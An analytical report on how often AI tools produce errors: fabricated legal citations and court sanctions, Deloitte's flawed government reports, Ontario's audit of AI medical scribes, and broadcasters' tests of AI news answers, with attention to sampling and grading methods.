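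There is good evidence that errors get past people who have strong reasons to check for them. Law Sites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* describes a California appeal in which the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fake citations but refused to award the opposing lawyers their costs, because they had not reported the fakes or even detected them. Nearly all the legal quotations in the opening brief were invented, according to the court's opinion, which is reproduced by APTA (2025), an American transport association. In Georgia, a prosecutor cited non-existent cases in a brief opposing a new trial for a woman convicted of murder, and false citations from the prosecution ended up in the trial judge's order. Land (2026) dealt with the consequences in *Payne v. State*, the state supreme court's opinion. Charlotin has run his own checking software on some filings, and it identified at least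 two hallucinations in a brief from a Kansas case where the court had not established whether there were any.

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered, while Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse. Neither can show that the other is wrong without a rate.

Researchers have come closer to measuring the rate of invented references in scientific papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references across 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. The study checked papers directly instead of waiting for complaints, so it could find errors that editors had missed. It concluded that journals and preprint sites catch only a fraction of hallucinated references. Researchers could measure how often cited court cases don't exist by looking up every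 citation in a random sample of filings. To find out how often real cases fail to support the argument, lawyers would have to spend many hours reading them.

### Tests of legal research tools

Another approach is to test the tools. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put just over 200 legal questions to research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. These products search a collection of legal documents, then have a language model write an answer from the results. Sellers had advertised this method as avoiding or even eliminating hallucinations. The researchers fixed their study plan in advance and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

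The products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model of the period, but far more often than advertised. Searching real documents makes a model less likely to invent a case, but it can still misread a real one.

These figures describe products from 2024, and the models behind such tools have improved greatly since then. The researchers also chose the questions, and made some deliberately difficult, so even in 2024 the figures did not measure how often the tools were wrong in lawyers' everyday work. UNC Law Library was still citing them in June 2026. A newer test by the legal AI company Harvey examined whole briefs written by AI. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or conceded points needlessly. Lookup software would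 catch none of these errors, because the cited cases exist.

### Penalties and rules about checking

Courts have responded to false citations with anything from a warning to the loss of the right to appear. People representing themselves often get a warning, while lawyers can face much heavier penalties. Charlotin records a Colorado case from November 2025 in which a filing that included four fabricated cases and a repealed law led to a fine of $3,000 and a further $25,000 in costs. In a patent dispute in Kansas, a judge fined one lawyer $5,000, revoked his admission to the court and fined two others $3,000 each. The judge also ordered one of those two to file a certificate describing internal procedures for future filings, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence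 use* reports that Georgia's supreme court suspended the prosecutor in the *Payne* case.

Judges often punish the cover-up along with the error. Renfer, the government lawyer in *Fivehouse*, first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. Neither that explanation nor the statement he read out at a hearing in March 2026 mentioned AI. He disclosed it only when the judge went through the false quotations one by one, and then said that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. According to news reports cited in the decision, the Justice Department fired him the next day. The judge limited the penalty to a public reprimand because Renfer had already lost so much.

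Courts have differed on whether to make lawyers certify that they have checked their filings. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Many commenters objected that existing rules already required accuracy. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder instead. In late May 2026, Florida's supreme court began requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

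A certificate of this kind is self-attestation, a person's own statement that they have met a requirement, without outside evidence. It makes it harder to plead ignorance later, and it may prompt an honest lawyer to check. But a careless lawyer can sign it without checking anything, just as they signed the brief. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a study of 114 American cases involving lawyers, Pfefferkorn predicts that some will certify that they understand the risks of AI and then file a false brief. A document that looks like a check can also contain errors. In an Indiana case, a man representing himself asked permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index" that contained more hallucinations.

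In January 2026, a federal court in Montana went further, ordering a self-represented litigant who had cited three fabricated cases to file paper copies of the source for every authority he cited. This makes it hard to cite a case that doesn't exist, though people can submit fabricated copies too, as happened in *Mata*. It also lets the other side check the quotations immediately. Somebody still has to read the source to tell whether it supports the argument.

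There is little evidence on whether any of this works. Cases kept multiplying after the fines in *Mata* and after the American Bar Association, the main national lawyers' organisation, issued guidance in July 2024. This doesn't prove that penalties fail, because AI use was growing quickly and there might have been even more cases without them. Cases appear to have declined in 2026, but Charlotin attributes this mostly to better tools. A proper test would compare random samples of filings from similar courts with and without a verification rule, counting errors by reading the filings instead of waiting for judges to complain.

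Fear of punishment may also do little to deter the lawyers most likely to get into trouble. Of the law firms in Pfefferkorn's cases, 90% were solo practices or had 25 lawyers or fewer. Lawyers at small firms often have heavy caseloads and nobody to check their work. The 90% figure calls for some caution, because small firms are common and large ones may catch more of their errors before filing. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified the AI tool, which makes it hard to say which products or ways of working cause the most errors.

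### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

No opposing lawyer or judge checks a consultant's report. In late 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review an automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their job-search obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. One of the report's criticisms was that the department could not properly trace the system's rules to the legislation behind them.

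Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, noticed that the report attributed a nonexistent book to a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. Rudge told the Associated Press in October 2025 that he had found up to 20 errors in the report. He thought the worst was an invented quotation from a judge in a federal court case about Robodebt, an earlier scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The quotation misstated the law in a report meant to assess whether the government was complying with it.

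The department published a corrected version on 3 October 2025. Deloitte had removed the false references and the invented quotation, and now disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, and the department also said the substance and recommendations were unchanged.

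Deloitte could be right about that. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina noted in *Fivehouse* that Renfer's legal arguments were valid even though his quotations were not, and Hersh's side won its appeal. A review of a computer system can also draw on documents, interviews and tests, none of which depend on a book about welfare law. Rudge told The Guardian that he hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate because its conclusions agreed with other evidence.

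But he also pointed out that where the first version had supported a claim with one false reference, the corrected version sometimes had five or more real ones. Rudge inferred that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. If the authors had taken it from a real book and an AI tool had only garbled the title, they could have replaced the false reference with the right one.

His inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The authors might have known from their own work that a claim was true and used AI to find literature to support it. That would be sloppy, but it wouldn't undermine the claim. Or the AI tool might have produced both the claim and the reference, in which case Deloitte had no evidence for the claim when it first published it. The new references may show that the claim is true, but they can't show how Deloitte arrived at it, because someone who searches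 for support after writing a sentence will tend to keep the sources that agree with it.

An auditor could settle the matter by checking Deloitte's working papers for dated notes of the interview, document or test behind each claim that had carried a false reference. If there were none, the rest of the report would need checking too, because other claims could have come from the same source without a false reference to reveal it. A statement that the findings are unaffected can't replace this check, particularly when it comes from the firm that was paid for them.

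Lawyers sometimes correct their filings in the same limited way. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. His firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 of its staff, and he led its AI subcommittee. The court made him personally pay $2,500. In June 2026 Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, reported that a campaign group's lawyers had replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them.

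Deloitte used a similar defence in Canada. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid the firm nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to deal with shortages of health workers. In November 2025 a local news outlet, The Independent, reported that the plan cited at least four research papers that did not exist. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of the citations, not to write the report. This suggests that at least some claims came before their references, as Rudge suspected had happened in Australia.

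KPMG, another accounting firm, has had the same trouble. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) describes a KPMG publication about AI that contained AI hallucinations. It also cites a warning that false citations are on the rise from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text. Courts can be stricter than Deloitte's client was. In November 2025, a German court found apparently AI-generated fabrications in the work of an expert it was due to pay, and reduced the fee to zero.

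## Medical notes written by AI and audited in Ontario

Few people can check a medical note, because usually only the doctor and the patient heard the conversation behind it. Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, says in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that 28% of Canadian physicians use an AI scribe, which writes the first draft of the note. Ontario tested scribes before recommending them to its doctors. The Auditor General of Ontario later examined how the province had chosen them and reported in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) that all 20 approved products had made errors in the province's test.

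### From conversation to note

An AI scribe records the consultation, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. A language model then selects the important details and arranges them under headings such as history, examination, diagnosis and plan. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it, and other clinicians treat the signed note as a record of what happened.

Substitutions often start in the transcript. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic where *pantoprazole*, a stomach drug, became *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". A doctor would probably notice that error, but plausible substitutions are more dangerous. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) reports that one geriatrician's scribe described a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week as abstaining from alcohol.

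Omissions can occur when the model condenses the transcript. Deciding what a note can safely leave out takes judgement, as the review *For the record* points out. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note kept the doctor's advice but left out the diagnosis.

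The model can also invent material. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. During one call the doctor said that an examination was impossible, yet the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. Sometimes a scribe records the right procedure but misstates whether it has happened. One doctor planned to arrange a heart tracing, and the note recorded it as already done.

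### The province's test

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, invited makers of AI scribes to bid for a place on an approved list. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and they sent back the notes their systems produced. Medical professionals from the provincial agency Ontario Health and from OntarioMD, which helps doctors use digital tools, judged whether each note was an accurate and complete summary. The recordings let them check the notes against what was said, which a reviewer of an ordinary medical note often cannot do.

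| Error in the notes | Approved products (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Invented content, such as a referral or blood test that nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missing key details about mental health in at least one of the two tests | 17 |
| Missing some or all of the mental-health information across both tests | 6 |

Some of the invented details could affect a patient's care. One note included "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses.

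These figures count products that made an error at least once, so the 12 that named the wrong drug do not mean that scribes get 60% of prescriptions wrong. The auditor general does not give the number of faulty notes, but the mental health figures allow an estimate. If six products left out details in both notes and another 11 did so in one, 23 of the 40 notes were incomplete.

The auditor general took these results from the graders' comments and did not retest the scribes. The people running the purchase therefore had evidence of the errors before the products were approved.

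Two recordings are very few for judging a product. A scribe that makes a serious error in one note in ten will make none in either recording 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Even a scribe that makes a serious error in half its notes will pass one time in four. The province would have needed 29 recordings for a 95% chance of catching the scribe that errs in one note in ten (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95).

The test could therefore show that a product makes mistakes, but a result with no mistakes would have been little evidence that the product was reliable. The results are also hard to generalise because they come from only two conversations. If one recording contained a drug name that was difficult to hear, that name might account for many of the 12 wrong drugs. Two recordings cannot cover the range of accents, languages and medical specialties in Ontario's clinics.

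### How Supply Ontario scored the bids

The purchase had two stages. In the first, vendors declared that their products met mandatory requirements, including security controls and comprehensive notes. Those that did so competed for 530 points in the second.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
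| Security, including risk assessments and outside reports | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Price, training and ease of use | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls on bias | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy carried 4% of the points. A vendor needed 371 points in total but had no minimum to reach on any criterion in this stage. A vendor that scored zero on accuracy, security and bias could still have earned:

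530 − 20 − 93 − 10 = 407

That is 36 points more than it needed. The rules gave far more weight to a local presence than to accurate notes. A vendor with no points for its presence in Ontario could have scored at most 371, so it would have needed full marks on everything else.

Judging by the averages, few if any approved vendors scored near zero on all three criteria. But an average of 12 out of 20 for accuracy is low for a product that writes medical records, and the rules did not require Supply Ontario to reject a vendor for low accuracy.

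Supply Ontario replied that the mandatory requirements and the points together gave enough weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. A vendor cannot make up for failing a mandatory requirement by scoring well elsewhere, so this would be a good argument if someone had checked those requirements. But in the first stage Supply Ontario relied on the vendors' own declarations.

### Taking the vendors' word for it

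The accuracy test also relied on trust, because vendors produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor general warned that a vendor could have altered a note or processed a recording several times. Because a language model's output varies, a vendor could have picked the best of several notes and submitted it unedited. If a scribe makes a serious error in half its notes and each attempt is independent, five attempts at one recording will yield at least one note without such an error 97% of the time.

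The auditor general did not report that any vendor had done this. The notes of all 20 approved vendors contained errors, which suggests that any vendor that tried did it poorly.

Supply Ontario also asked for security documents, or a date by which the vendor could provide them. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted neither an outside auditor's report on their controls nor a recognised security certificate. Five submitted no threat or privacy assessments. All 20 declared that they had the necessary documents. When a vendor submitted an outside report, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. They accepted vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada. They asked vendors to describe their controls for bias but not to provide test results.

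This is self-attestation again. A careless vendor can sign a declaration as easily as a careless lawyer can, and vendors also have a strong commercial reason to sign. If a vendor already has an outside report, a buyer can ask for a copy with little effort, and learns something useful if the vendor doesn't produce it.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes and study health technology, consider this the most important finding of the audit. They write in *If AI scribes were the test run* (Healthy Debate) that doctors had been assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements. A doctor who chose a scribe from the list could reasonably assume that somebody had checked it. Vescera (2026), in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website*, found that one approved vendor's website carried testimonials from doctors who apparently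 did not exist. False testimonials are a good reason to ask for evidence of the vendor's other claims, though they don't prove that its scribe writes bad notes.

The province also relied on doctors without checking what they did. Under OntarioMD's guidelines, doctors were supposed to review each note, but they didn't have to confirm in the software that they had. The auditor general recommended requiring this confirmation, but it too would be self-attestation, and a hurried doctor could confirm a note without reading it.

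### Whether newer scribes have solved the problem

Critics object that the audit was based on old technology. The province tested the scribes in 2024, and Falk called it "not news" that scribes of that period hallucinated. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop a scribe, told Glauser that today's models are much more accurate.

Fox and colleagues provide the best test of this objection. Between June and August 2026, the three AI scribes they tested produced 565 notes from recorded or scripted consultations, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure. The scribes had no access to patient records. Such access might have prevented some invented names and dates. Excluding those errors, 24.8% of the notes contained a verified failure.

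The errors resemble those in Ontario. One scribe replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. Another recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

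The 31.3% figure depends heavily on the standard for counting an error. The researchers used model judges, AI models that grade the output of other AI systems. One model proposed errors, and two others tried to refute the more important ones, with a third to break ties. When the researchers replaced the strict instructions with lenient ones on a sample, the share of proposed errors that a judge accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure, depending on the standard.

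Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which errors the judges had accepted. They thought 32 of the 33 accepted errors in their samples were real, which suggests that few were false alarms. But they also thought all 13 rejected ones were real. Either the judges were too strict, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

Scribes may well have improved since 2024, but nobody can calculate by how much from these two tests, because Ontario counted products and Fox and colleagues counted notes. Current products still make the kinds of mistakes the province found. The age of the scribes also doesn't affect the auditor general's criticism of the purchase, because buyers who rely on vendors' declarations cannot tell whether this year's version is better than last year's.

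Neither test compared the scribes with people, who also make mistakes, but University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) does. Eleven scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. However, these clinicians worked from a recording, while a doctor in a busy clinic writes notes between patients and may do worse. The rating scale also has problems. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two people used a version of it to rate the same emergency-department notes, and their scores barely agreed.

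### Errors in real clinics

Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible for procurement, raised a different objection. He stressed in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* that the errors happened while the province was reviewing the scribes, not while doctors were using them. That is true, and the simulated visits harmed no patients. But such tests are meant to predict what will happen with patients, and studies in real clinics have found similar errors.

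*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of these, hallucinations in 11.5%, and, in 9.3%, information from the visit that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included. About two thirds had no reported problem. In 5.3%, the doctors found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed.

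The doctors were volunteers who had adopted the technology early, and they assessed their own patients' notes from memory, usually on the same day. They could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher. But some reported omissions may have been matters of preference, because the survey asked whether the draft lacked anything the doctor would have included.

### How well doctors correct the drafts

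The most serious objection, which Li and Falk both raise, is that the province tested drafts, whereas doctors review the notes before they enter patients' records. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compares the scribe to a medical student whose notes the doctor has to correct.

Good evidence shows that doctors correct many drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication, with some passages in more than one category. Only 7% involved tone or expressions of certainty. In one example, a clinician changed a dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. Some edits added details that the clinician's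 specialty required rather than fixing errors. Because the sample included only notes that someone had edited, the study could not measure how often doctors sign a faulty draft unchanged.

At Davis, the scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Doctors typically changed 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another an average of 69.3%.

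The amount of editing doesn't prove whether a doctor checked a note carefully. The doctors found no problem in about two thirds of the drafts they assessed, so all of the unedited notes could have been correct. A doctor can also rewrite the style of a note and miss a wrong dose. The measure that matters is the detection rate, the share of real errors that a checker notices. To measure it, someone would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the visits. Neither of the California studies did this, and Fox and colleagues did not measure what doctors would have caught.

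Some serious errors would remain even if doctors caught most of them. If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts at Davis contained a potentially serious error, about 400 drafts did. If doctors had corrected nine in ten of those drafts, they would still have signed about 40 with an error of this kind.

Omissions are also harder to catch than errors that appear in the note. A doctor can compare a drug name on the screen with their memory of the visit, but an omission leaves nothing on the screen to check. AI checkers have the same difficulty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the study by Fox and colleagues, nearly all the model judges could check what a note contained but did little better than chance at detecting what was missing. Clinicians can also accept wrong advice from an AI too readily.

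Some doctors take precautions during the visit. Li repeats key details back to patients, and others spell out drug names or give both the brand and generic names. This makes the scribe more likely to transcribe the conversation correctly, but the language model can still leave something out afterwards.

Checking also takes time, and saving time is part of a scribe's appeal. Glauser cites an American study in which scribes reduced paperwork by 16 minutes for every eight hours of patient care. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in eight hours, an extra 48 seconds of checking per note would use up the whole saving. Doctors might still want a scribe because it lets them look at the patient instead of the keyboard, but a health system can't plan to use the saved minutes for other work and also expect much more thorough review.

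Official guidance does little to resolve this. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents that bear on scribes, 13 of which address them directly. Those 13 treat the clinician's review as the central safeguard. Atiku found that the documents don't specify the support clinicians need to detect errors, and recommends that future guidance define a reasonable check and set aside time for it. Doctors who review the notes are therefore responsible for them, but their review doesn't establish that the signed notes are accurate.

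### Supply Ontario's response

The auditor general made five recommendations to Supply Ontario. The agency rejected one part of them, a call to give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight in future AI purchases. It agreed to set minimum scores, but its reply mentions them only as a way to emphasise security and privacy. A future vendor could still score zero on accuracy and win approval unless the agency sets a minimum for that too.

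Some of its other commitments are firm. All current scribe contracts now require an annual outside auditor's report on the vendor's controls, and vendors in future AI purchases will have to submit bias test results. Others are weaker than the word "agrees" suggests. The auditor general asked for mandatory live demonstrations, but Supply Ontario said only that it would "consider" them. It will also explore with vendors whether future scribes could require doctors to confirm they have reviewed each note.

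A live demonstration would stop a vendor from choosing the best of several attempts, but two live consultations are as small a sample as two recordings. The recommendations on scoring and demonstrations apply only to future purchases. Neither the auditor general nor Supply Ontario proposed retesting notes from the 20 approved scribes, although vendors can change their products after approval.

Canada Health Infoway, a digital-health organisation, took a different approach in a later national programme, which offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a year's free use of a scribe. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that an outside advisory group set the requirements and took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. By June 2026 the programme had supported more than 11.5 million patient visits. Ontario's auditor general will check on Supply Ontario's progress two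 and five years after the audit.

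## Broadcasters' test of news answers from AI assistants

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger output audit than Ontario's, which judged each scribe on two recordings. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked four AI assistants the same 30 questions about the news, and their journalists graded about 2,700 answers. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quotes that figure and also cites a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

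### How the journalists graded the answers

The organisers chose the questions from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The main results cover 2,709 answers and exclude refusals, technical failures and ungraded answers. Some broadcasters added questions, which brought the total to just over 3,000 answers.

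The organisers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists, who graded each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, or whether the cited sources support the claims
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- whether the assistant adds opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster
- whether a non-expert gets enough context to understand the answer

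For each criterion, a journalist could record no problem, some problem, a significant problem or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

Some errors were easy to recognise, as when Copilot's answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. Other errors became clear only when the answer was checked against its source. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but the researchers had examined only 29 of the 219 events in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The journalists treated this as a failure to provide context.

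### What the 45% counts

If minor problems are included, 81% of the answers had something wrong. By criterion, 31% of answers had significant problems with sourcing, 20% with accuracy, 14% with context and 6% with each of the other two. These figures add up to more than the 45% of answers that had a significant problem, because one answer could fail on several criteria.

The 45% therefore includes answers that weren't false, and the 20% for accuracy is closer to what most people would mean by the share of false answers. An answer with every fact right still counted as having a significant sourcing problem if it had no link to a specific page, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link.

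| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts, apart from quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini did worst overall because of its sourcing, although it had the lowest rate of significant factual errors outside quotations. Without Gemini, the headline figure would have been about 34%.

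Missing links still matter because they leave a reader with little to check. Even the journalists found checking slow, and some feedback suggested that checking a single answer could take several hours.

### The margin of error

The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.45 and n = 2,709, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points, or 1.8 for 3,000 answers. This formula treats every answer as an independent draw. But the study had only 30 questions, with about 90 answers to each, and a hard question tends to cause problems for several assistants in several languages. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could have produced a noticeably different result.

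To allow for this, statisticians multiply the margin by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With m = 90 and a ρ of only 0.05, which is an illustration and not a measurement, the margin grows from 1.9 points to 4.4.

The results also varied by broadcaster, ranging from 26% to 67%. There were 23 sets of grades, because the Finnish broadcaster Yle graded answers in two languages, and each set covered about 120 answers. If the differences were due only to chance, nearly all the results would have fallen between 36% and 54%. The EBU suggests several possible reasons for the variation, including the assistants' weaker command of some languages and differences in how journalists applied the scale.

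A wider margin doesn't make the assistants look much better, since 40% would also be a poor result. The margin matters more for small differences, such as the one between Copilot and ChatGPT, so the study doesn't reliably show which of the two did better.

### Who did the grading

The organisers gave the journalists written and video briefings and worked examples. Each broadcaster's team then checked that evidence supported every significant problem the journalists had reported. This would have removed false alarms but was less likely to find errors that a journalist had overlooked, so it probably lowered the figures slightly.

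The study does not report how often two journalists would have given the same answer the same grade, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 26% and 67% comes from strict graders and how much from bad answers. Having two people separately grade a random sample of the answers would have measured this agreement.

The broadcasters also had an interest in the result. Assistants compete with them for audiences, and the report calls for regulators to act and for publishers to have more control over their content. CBC/Radio-Canada, which graded answers in English and French, is among the media companies suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Hiding the assistants' names helped keep the journalists from favouring one assistant over another, but the journalists knew an AI had written every answer. The organisers could have tested for bias against AI by mixing in answers written by people.

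On the other hand, a broadcaster's staff know their own reporting better than anyone. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT as a critic of Hungary's then prime minister, Viktor Orbán. SVT's journalists could tell at once that this was wrong, while an outsider would have had to search its archive. Any bias the staff have is also more likely to affect borderline judgements about tone or context than factual questions such as who is pope.

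### Whether the test resembled normal use

The broadcasters began their questions with "Use NPR sources where possible", each inserting its own name, to see how the assistants handled their journalism. The EBU thinks this instruction may have led Gemini to write "according to" a broadcaster without linking to it. Journalists found false or uncheckable statements about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Most people don't include such an instruction, so Gemini's 72% rate of sourcing problems may be partly a product of the test.

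In other respects the test was easier than normal use. Many broadcasters block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks while collecting the answers. The organisers also had to choose the questions well in advance, so few concerned breaking news, which assistants handle badly.

### Newer results

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of 362 answers in that round and 37% of 237 answers in the 2025 round. The simple margin of error on this 14-point fall is about 8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin of error. The second round had fewer fast-moving stories, which probably helped the assistants, but it used only free versions, while the first had used paid versions of three of the four.

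NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, found the opposite trend. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the share of chatbot responses containing false information in its tests rose from 18% to 35% in a year. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in August 2025. If the 18% is a share of all questions, about 26% of the answers given in 2024 contained false information, so the end of refusals explains roughly half of the rise.

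All these figures describe old products. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the EBU's test, and AI companies have since released several generations of better models. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with the newer models, and the newer tests measure different things.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare, and half of them did assume that the false story was true. But this stress test, unlike the EBU's study, included a comparison with ordinary search. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

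Full Fact, which asked chatbots questions every day and showed how their answers change, graded responses to 22 questions by hand. On the more sensitive civic topics, no response repeated the central falsehood. Some responses presented outdated figures as current or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

*Introducing NewsBench*, by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, reports the largest of the newer tests. About 30% of the 12,542 answers it collected from four chatbots contained at least one factual error, with rates from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. Claude's rate was 41%, although it had been one of the two best chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 test. The two results are compatible because NewsGuard checks whether a chatbot repeats a known false story, while Forum AI also counts smaller errors, such as a share price that is off by a few dollars.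 Forum AI could test so many answers because it used AI models to grade them.

### Grading claim by claim

Automated audits of this kind usually have three steps. Software first splits an answer into single claims. "Leo XIV, an American, succeeded Francis in May 2025" contains three, about his nationality, his predecessor and the date. The software then fetches the page the answer cites or searches for other evidence. Finally, a model judges whether the evidence supports each claim. The method suits claims that can be checked against a text, but checking a claim about an AI-run experiment may require the data and code.

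*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces the two standard scores, citation recall and citation precision, to a 2023 benchmark. Recall is the share of claims that their citations support, and precision is the share of citations that help support a claim. Small models trained only to compare a claim with a text can match large ones as judges at a fraction of the cost.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) applied the method to the summaries above Google's search results, which reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). They ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and split the summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11% of them. About 4% conflicted with the cited page, and for 7% the software found nothing on the subject in the text it could retrieve. Some of that 7% may have been supported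 by parts of the page that the software failed to read. Google told NPR that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages.

The 11% is a share of claims, while the EBU's 45% is a share of answers, so the two aren't directly comparable. If each claim has an 11% chance of lacking support and the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 69% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89¹⁰). Real errors cluster, so the true figure is probably lower.

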